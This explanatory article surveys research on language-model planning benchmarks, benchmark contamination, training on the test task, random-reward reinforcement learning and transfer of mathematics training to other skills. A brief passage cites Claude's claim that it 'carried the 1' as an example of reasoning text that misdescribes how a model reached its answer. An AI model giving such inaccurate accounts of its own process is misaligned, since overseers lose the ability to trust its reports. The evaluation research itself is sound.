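OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an obvious candidate for these tests because it had grown out of Q*, which LeCun had guessed was an attempt at planning. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6% of them, and none had reached 5% on the disguised version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the undisguised problems, 52.8% of those with misleading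 names and 37.3% of those with random names.

o1-preview did less well on bigger problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 undisguised ones that required at least 20 steps. The researchers also changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could work. o1-preview recognised 27 of these as impossible but produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each. Running o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

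### The case against planning

Kambhampati had long argued that language models do not plan. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* compared them to a giant, not very truthful memory that works like the fast, intuitive thinking psychologists call System 1. Planning belongs to the slow, deliberate System 2, and he saw nothing in how these models are built to suggest that they could do it. He calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval", according to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*. On this view, a model that produces a travel plan has blended many travel plans from its training data, and the result may or may not work.

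The theoretical argument against planning is that a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem is, but finding a plan takes more computation as the problem grows. Maar and colleagues quote Kambhampati's conclusion that such a system can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. They reply that it could still plan heuristically. People also have limited planning abilities, yet they plan what they are about to say.

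The argument is also about single tokens, and a reasoning model can use more test-time compute on a harder problem by writing more of them. Kambhampati and his co-authors conceded a good deal of this in 2024, when they described o1 as seemingly trained to be an "approximate reasoner", unlike the earlier approximate retrievers.

The empirical argument was that models performed far worse when the names were disguised. This was a strong argument because disguising the names separates the puzzle from its familiar wording, and ordinary language models in 2024 did as badly as Kambhampati's theory predicted. Giving GPT-4 a key for translating the names back helped very little, and it still solved only 10% of the puzzles.

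Kambhampati also doubts that the reasoning text of newer models shows how they reach their answers, an argument Gary Marcus credits to him in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding shows that this doubt is reasonable. But the doubt is about how a model finds a plan, and a program can check the plan without that information.

### Language models against planning programs

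In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a much harder test, which they later extended to models released in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

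| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program, a 2023 winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its successes when random strings replaced the names in the tasks, so familiar wording can't account for most of its successes. But it wrote many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. The argument about constant computation leaves out this kind of increase.

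Despite the disguise, Gemini's reasoning text showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes as Sokoban. In those domains it could have drawn on strategies from its training data. But it never recognised the other four domains, and there it solved only slightly fewer tasks than without the disguise: four fewer in one domain and one fewer in each of the other three.

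A defender of the retrieval theory could answer that the model retrieves methods instead of wording, and some results support this. Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks with a well-known routine, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. The routine always works and requires no search, because any move can be undone. The model also solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a worker collects tools along a one-way path and can't return for one left behind. That resembles the wedding problem, but a worker who simply picks up every tool avoids the trap.

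Sokoban has no such rule. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good, so the solver has to look ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The model also fell well behind in Miconic, which is about running a lift and where the planning programs solved every task, so the pattern isn't perfect. Still, the total of 245 probably overstates how well the model handles problems where it might have to take back an early choice.

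*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports more favourable results for Gemini 3 Pro, which found plans close to the shortest possible in Blocksworld and in a graph puzzle with the same structure but no blocks. The number of thinking tokens it used grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was carrying out a procedure step by step, since token use would have grown much faster with a brute-force search.

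Other tests measure the separate skills that planning involves. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) reports that nearly all the models tested scored below 65% on questions such as which actions are possible in a given situation. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) put 1,040 of these questions to models that answered directly, reasoned first, or kept notes in a file. It found evidence of two distinct planning abilities, so a model may be good at one kind of planning and poor at another.

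Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan is "settling", and as a question about ability, it largely has settled. A model that writes valid plans of more than 200 steps for new tasks with meaningless names can choose a sequence of steps towards a goal. It may do so by applying a general method it has learned, but many people plan that way too. Kambhampati was right about the models he tested, but his broader claim that nothing in their design would allow planning has not held up.

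His practical objections have held up better. A language model still can't guarantee that its plan is correct, so he recommends pairing it with a program that checks each plan and sends back the faulty ones. In earlier tests by his group, this arrangement solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems with models that did much worse on their own. Language models also still need far more hardware than planning programs. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the planning programs ran on a single processor core with eight gigabytes of memory.

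### Mathematics and planning scores side by side

Few studies give the same models both kinds of test, but separate results allow a rough comparison. The planning scores for the first three models come from the 600 small Blocksworld problems, without a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5's scores come from the much harder set of 360 tasks.

| Model | Mathematics | Planning, ordinary names | Planning, disguised names |
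|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% on GSM8K | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% on MATH | 35.5% | 0% |
| o1 | 94.8% on MATH | 97.8% (preview version) | 52.8% (preview version) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% on the 2025 AIME | 57% | 42% |

A model can score well on mathematics problems and still plan badly, and GPT-4 in 2023 is the clearest example. It had a high score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, but it failed about two-thirds of the Blocksworld planning problems with ordinary names and solved only one of the 600 with disguised names.

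o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o in both mathematics and planning. This is only weak evidence that one ability lies behind both, because OpenAI changed a great deal between the two models, and later models tend to be better than earlier ones at almost everything. Comparing two models from the same period, one much better at mathematics and the other at planning, would be more informative than comparing successive models.

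It is now reasonable to guess that a new reasoning model that does well on the AIME can also plan, because of how similar models have done on planning tasks. The AIME itself does not require much planning.

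## Could a high mathematics score come from memorised or rehearsed problems?

GSM8K, MATH and old AIME exams are all on the web with their answers, so a model may score well because it saw the problems in training. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported on 52 benchmarks, and found that at least one lab's models had passed 80% on 27 of them. They write that it is "generally unknown" whether such scores come mainly from better models or from test problems in the training data.

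A high score can have three explanations:

- Contamination: the model's training data contained the test problems, or close copies of them.
- Training on the test task: the lab trained the model on many problems of the same kind, but not on the test problems themselves.
- General skill: the model can solve problems of this difficulty, including kinds that nobody prepared it for.

On the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, a contaminated model may simply recall the answer, $616. A model with task training has practised on thousands of word problems about buying, selling and sharing, and has learned what they usually require. A model with general skill would also manage the same arithmetic in a badly written invoice. All three explanations can be partly true of one model, but they predict different results when someone changes the problems.

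| Explanation | Same problem, new numbers | New problem of the same kind | Equally hard problem of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Training on the test task | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| General skill | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |

The first column is the least reliable, because a model that has memorised a worked solution, not just the answer, may be able to put new numbers into it.

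Developers can search their training data for test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K, two years of the AIME and 500 problems from MATH. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. But this kind of search covers only the data the developer added, not the data the underlying model was already trained on. Outsiders usually have access to neither, so they have to test the model's behaviour.

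### New problems to match the old ones

In 2024 the cleanest test of this kind came from the data company Scale AI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of steps, without help from a language model. In one of them, Lee bought six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 from the trade, so at what price should he sell? (He needs $4 more per share, so $44.)

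The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem if the two answers differed. After a further review and the removal of problems that made the answers larger than GSM8K's, 1,205 remained. Scale AI kept them private so they would not end up in training data too.

A lower score on new problems indicates contamination only if the new problems are no harder. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and a new one. People picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

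The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and models from the French lab Mistral scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

Even the affected models had not just memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

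The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers removed the test problems from the training data, or because the models had become good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for only one model, so they lean towards the second explanation.

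They also checked whether the drops came from memorisation. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop.

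Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training problems similar to those in GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either practice could inflate a score even if the training data contained no test problems.

### How much of a score is luck

A model's score also depends on which problems happen to be in the test. If a model has a probability p of solving a randomly chosen problem of a certain kind, its score on n such problems has a standard error of:

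√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on a 30-problem AIME benchmark has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. Two models that solve 23 and 25 of the problems, scoring 77% and 83%, could easily be equally good.

Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, have each model answer every problem four times. They use the same formula but count all the answers, so n becomes 120 and the standard error falls to under 4 points. This is a fair estimate of how much the score would change if the model took the same exam again, but it understates how much the score could change on a different exam of the same difficulty. For example, if a model always solves the same 24 problems and fails the other six, the three extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new problems.

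Larger tests have less of this problem. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and GSM1k has 1,205. For a model that scores around 80% on both, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 1 or 2 points but is very unlikely to produce a drop of 8.

### Changing the names and numbers

Altering old problems, which researchers call a perturbation test, takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 problems in all, and gave them to 25 models.

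For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones. The difference was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version cuts the price again after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The longest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, bringing the cost to $18. Scores fell with each addition. The researchers hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

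Others soon objected to the statistics. There are 5,000 altered problems but only 100 originals, so a score of 90% on the originals has a standard error of 3 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three models did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better. The post also found weak evidence of a general decline when it considered the models together.

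The post also found that the altered problems could be harder. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never generate the original. Using a separate test of addition, the post estimated that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original's and 82.1% of the time with the template's. The model's actual scores were 88.0% on the original problems and 82.1% on the altered ones. If the other templates are like this one, arithmetic errors could account for most of the drop.

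That test treated the original and altered problems as unrelated, which made it less sensitive than comparing each altered problem with its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took this pairing into account when they reran the experiment on 20 of the models, and found a significant change for eight. They also confirmed that the altered problems contained larger numbers overall, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to match the original ranges. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of the four other prompt formats they tried, such as asking for the solution as a short computer program.

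So the results from changing the names and numbers are weak evidence of memorisation, at least for most of these models. GSM1k is stronger evidence because its makers matched the size of the answers.

### Adding facts that don't matter

GSM-Symbolic's most striking result came from another test, which added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

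Scores fell by up to 65%, and ICLR Blogposts agrees that every model did significantly worse here. Most models hardly improved when given eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers and without the remark.

This error looks more like a habit from practice than the result of memorising the answer. In most school problems every number matters, and a phrase like "but five of them" usually means that something must be subtracted from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues likewise suggest that the training data contained similar phrases that did call for subtraction.

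The models in these two 2024 studies are now far behind the best. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems to which it had added irrelevant remarks, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write remarks for 945 problems. Scores fell about as much as in 2024.

But many of the remarks were not clearly irrelevant. In a basketball problem, for example, the remark is that a later review downgraded three of a player's shots from three points to two, which might well change the total. The post used another model, GPT-5.5, to judge every remark and kept only the 117 problems whose remarks GPT-5.5 considered irrelevant. The three models lost between 0 and 2 points on these problems, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

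GPT-4o is the most informative of the three, because the post used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. In 2024 its score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, yet it had no trouble with the 117 problems. This suggests that ambiguous questions caused a good deal of the earlier drop, and that later improvements in models are not the whole explanation. The filter may have removed too much, though, because GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may have rejected remarks that mislead language models. Such remarks don't always make a question ambiguous. The answer of 185 kiwis is hard to defend, for example, because small kiwis still count.

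### Problems from this year's contests

Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still requires the same line of reasoning as the original. They raise this objection to perturbation tests in general, including MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark of "hard perturbations" by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues. MathArena avoids this difficulty by testing models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event.

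Researchers can also use new contests to check old ones for contamination. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' scores to adjust for any difference in difficulty. A model that does as well as the top 5% of people on one exam should do about as well as the top 5% on the other. Many models scored higher on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40.

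With 30 problems in each exam, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 10 points, so an excess of 10 or even 20 points is weak evidence about any single model. Testing several models adds limited evidence because they all answered the same 60 problems, and the 2024 exam may have suited language models better than people. Still, luck is a poor explanation for an excess of 40 points. The excess was also much smaller for the Harvard–MIT tournament, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. Contamination is therefore the more likely explanation for the excess on the AIME.

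Some problems in new contests resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, and of one in that year's Harvard–MIT tournament. Most were among the easier problems, so the researchers don't think the overlap distorted the overall results.

Models released after a contest could also have trained on its problems. GPT-5, which scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, came out in August, six months after the exam. MathArena marks such scores for this reason. Models released before a contest provide better evidence because they can't have memorised its problems. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models did far better, including some that came out before the tournament.

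Newer models continue to do well on recent material. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 80.6% on MathArena's research questions. Contamination can still inflate a particular model's score on a particular test, but it can't be the main reason leading models are good at mathematics.

### Rewards from a coin toss

A 2025 result gave researchers another reason to be suspicious of old benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is meant to reward correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that when Rulin Shao and colleagues instead gave rewards at random, for the answer's format alone, or for wrong answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models still improved at mathematics.

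*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the score of one Qwen2.5-Math model on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain without giving the model any information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

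Wu and colleagues (2025) offered contamination as the explanation. They showed the Qwen model the first 60% of each of the 500 problems and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the model again and tested it on problems it can't have seen, and this time only correct rewards produced stable gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), even the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

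On this account, the training taught the model no mathematics and only brought out answers it had already stored. This leaves unexplained why the model did not give those answers before the training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* hypothesises that the false rewards push the model away from general reasoning and towards recall.

*Checking the Checkers* identifies at least two rival explanations. One involves clipping, which limits how far each training update can change the model. With random rewards, clipping can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style like computer code, which may suit these problems. The other is that the model was already strong, since random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open.

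A newer experiment shows that contamination alone can't explain high scores in every model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained no mathematics problem, only an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens. After 500 steps of training, the model's accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Prompts containing only the random tokens produced a very different result. Because the training included no problems, it can't have taught the model to solve them and must have drawn out an ability the model already had.

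Qwen2.5-Math completed half the MATH problems, which remains strong evidence that it had seen them. Both results also suggest caution about reported progress. If coin tosses can raise a score by 20 points or more, a higher score on an old benchmark does not show that a lab has found a better way to teach reasoning.

### Practising for the test

None of these checks would catch a lab that had trained its model on a million problems resembling GSM8K but none from its test set. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents a way to measure the effect of this kind of training. It compares 56 base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into chatbots, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

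They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report that they included questions and answers in the main training data, or chose that data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Newer models might also do better simply because their developers used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

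Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α describes how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. This advantage was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

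Next, they gave all 56 models the same practice. For GSM8K, this was three passes through about 600,000 mathematics problems from other collections, and for MMLU, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little. Afterwards, the newer models led by half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

The extra training might hide a real difference, so the researchers tested the method on older models. They gave copies of these models some practice, and the copies then led the originals by 22 points on GSM8K, much like the newer models. When both groups got the full practice, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, so the method removes an advantage that came only from practice.

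Another experiment suggests that the newer models' lead did not come from memorised answers. The standard way to score ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. With this method, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the lead came mostly from being better at taking multiple-choice tests.

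Practice also changed the ranking of model families. At first, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After the same practice, all three families did about equally well for the computing power used to train them.

Practice also affected emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, older models began to do better than guessing at about 10²² training operations. After practising on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth as many. Some smaller models had seemed to lack the ability only because they were unfamiliar with the test.

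Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Practice makes a benchmark score more informative about what a lab is trying to develop, but less informative about how well its model reasons in general. Suppose two labs use equal computing power, and one lab's model scores 60% on GSM8K while the other's scores 40%. If the second model also reaches 60% after a few days of practice, the 20-point gap shows that the first lab had trained for word problems or something much like them. The gap is useful evidence of the first lab's aims, but poor evidence that its model reasons better in general. A reader who took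 it as evidence of better reasoning would overestimate how well the model does on tasks that neither lab had trained for.

The first model is still better at the kind of problem it has practised. It would probably do just as well on GSM1k, because practice on one set of word problems helps with others. A school that wanted a homework helper would be right to choose it.

The study covers base models of up to 70 billion parameters, most of them much weaker than today's, so its exact figures may not apply to current reasoning models. But the practice it describes is now routine, as the training of Tülu 3 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows. When two labs' models differ by several points on the AIME, the gap may therefore reflect how much each was trained on competition problems. Outsiders can't check this by giving both models the same additional training, because the labs that make the leading models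 don't release them for retraining.

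## Do gains in mathematics carry over to other abilities?

Training a model on mathematics word problems makes it better at them, but may not make it better at programming, science or planning. Discussions of this question often confuse two claims. One is that a model with a high mathematics score will probably do well on other tests. The other is that training on mathematics improves other abilities, an effect researchers call transfer. Scores can be correlated without any transfer, just as children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older.

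### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sums up each model's ability in a single number, which would make little sense if scores on different benchmarks didn't move together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate that number using the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's mathematics and software indexes. A model's expected score depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability).

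The curve depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They picked WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with capability C should then score 1 / (1 + e^(−C)) on WinoGrande. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which gives 83%, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives 93%. The two models are much further apart on a harder benchmark, say one with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3 (invented numbers):

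GPT-4: 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (1.60 − 2.5))) ≈ 6%

GPT-5: 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (2.65 − 2.5))) ≈ 61%

Epoch AI has since rescaled the index, which is why current models have values above 160.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. One number per model still fitted the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The same scores were used to estimate the numbers, so this is weaker evidence of how well the curve would predict new results.

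A simpler check is to compare how two benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for two in different categories.

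These figures partly reflect the models' ages. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. Suppose a lab releases three models a year for three years, and each year's models beat all the earlier ones at both mathematics and coding. Within each year, however, the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at coding. The rank correlation across all nine models is 0.80, higher than Epoch AI's median, but someone choosing a coder from any one year's models would do best to pick the one with the lowest mathematics score.

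The same caution applies to the most impressive result for mathematics, which is that FrontierMath scores closely track the length of software task a model can complete. The evaluator METR estimates this length, called the model's time horizon, by how long the task takes people. In an analysis by Ho and colleagues, FrontierMath scores alone accounted for 97% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 85% for their combined index of benchmarks and 75% for GPQA Diamond, a science test. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Epoch AI says the models' ages partly explain the correlation between the two.

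In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying "general intelligence". Psychologists have argued about such patterns ever since. Researchers later applied the same kind of analysis to language models, with conflicting results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that year. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, because the number of factors means little unless the tests cover the relevant abilities.

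### Why scores might rise together

Greg Burnham offers two explanations for why scores in different domains rise together in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A real general factor, something like IQ in people, may lift every score at once. Or the scores may rise together only because labs want each release to improve in many domains and work on each one separately, for instance by buying training data for it.

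Tasks that no lab has worked on can help distinguish these explanations. Models should lag on such tasks if their gains come from separate work on each ability rather than from a general factor. Yet models have improved on Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from an unnamed game, although they probably never trained on that game. They also do nearly as well at rebuilding large software packages in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results are evidence against the most extreme version of the separate-work explanation. But programming in a rare language is still similar to programming in a common one, and Burnham thinks it less clear how far abilities extend to tasks more remote from the training, such as those whose results are hard to check.

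Comparing models from the same period also helps, because age can't explain the differences in their scores. If labs mostly work on each ability separately, these models should have very different strengths, depending on where each lab spent its money. Claude's lead in software and lag in mathematics fit this, though other labs' choices could have produced the same pattern.

Even if a general factor exists, it does not guarantee that gains in mathematics carry over to other abilities. Larger models trained on more text tend to improve at most things, which could lift mathematics and programming together without either helping the other. Burnham suggests that much of the index's growth might come from the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. In that case, training on mathematics would help with other tasks only if it extended that length. To measure the effect of mathematics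 training, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics, change nothing else, and test it on other tasks.

### Copying solutions or finding them

In reinforcement learning, a model finds its own solutions. Labs also use imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*

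They tested more than 20 open reasoning models and the base models behind them on 12 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics; other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. They measured transfer as follows:

transferability index = 100 × (mean relative gain on the other tests) / (mean relative gain on the mathematics tests)

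If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a relative gain of 50%) and its score on the other tests rises from 50 to 60 (a relative gain of 20%), the index is 40. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tests.

All nine models trained by imitation in the comparison had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, but eight had a positive index for reasoning tasks outside mathematics. All six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index for those reasoning tasks, and five also had a positive index for tasks that need little reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, most models that are good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains, but this is mainly true of tasks that need little reasoning.

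These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another by reinforcement learning from the correct answers alone. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
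|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

One of their examples helps explain the last row. Both models had to write an email resigning from a job, with the title in double angle brackets. The reinforcement-trained model departed from the base model's preferred wording at only 14 tokens, some of which related to the brackets. The imitation-trained model departed from it at 158, often with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which it had learned from the way its teacher model worked through hard mathematics.

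The trouble may come from copying another model rather than from imitation itself. In *ROSS* (2026), a model scored higher on programming and following instructions after imitating its own successful mathematics solutions.

The middle row of the table depends heavily on ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning. The reinforcement-trained model scored 65.4% on it, up from 10.7% for the base model. This gain is weak evidence that mathematics teaches planning, because 10.7% is less than one would expect from guessing, so the base model was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. Without ACPBench, the reinforcement-trained model's index for other reasoning falls from about 80 to about 15.

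Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and Huan's mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ACPBench, a set of planning questions, from 54.3% to 66.1%. A gain of about 12 points from mathematics training alone is still interesting, but it is less than a quarter of the gain first reported.

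### Training on one subject and testing on others

Several groups have since run similar experiments with reinforcement learning, and in some of them mathematics training also improved programming. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It improved at mathematics and code but got worse at a third group of tests, which included legal, medical and financial questions. Overall, it gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside mathematics, and this gap widened during training before levelling off. When the experiment started from a Llama model instead, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

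*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Of the four domains it studied, mathematics was the most useful to train on, and it improved performance in the other three. The largest gain was 25.9 points, in general reasoning. But general reasoning also improved with every other kind of training, so it may just be easy to improve.

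Other experiments suggest that training on other subjects improves mathematics more than training on mathematics improves other subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows by how many percentage points each test score rose.

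| Test | After mathematics training | After training on the test's own subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Science | 9.0 | 27.3 |
| Logic | 9.0 | 76.6 |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen so much mathematics that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what it had learned. This fits the earlier result that coin-toss rewards can raise mathematics scores. A jump in a model's mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that the added training was in mathematics.

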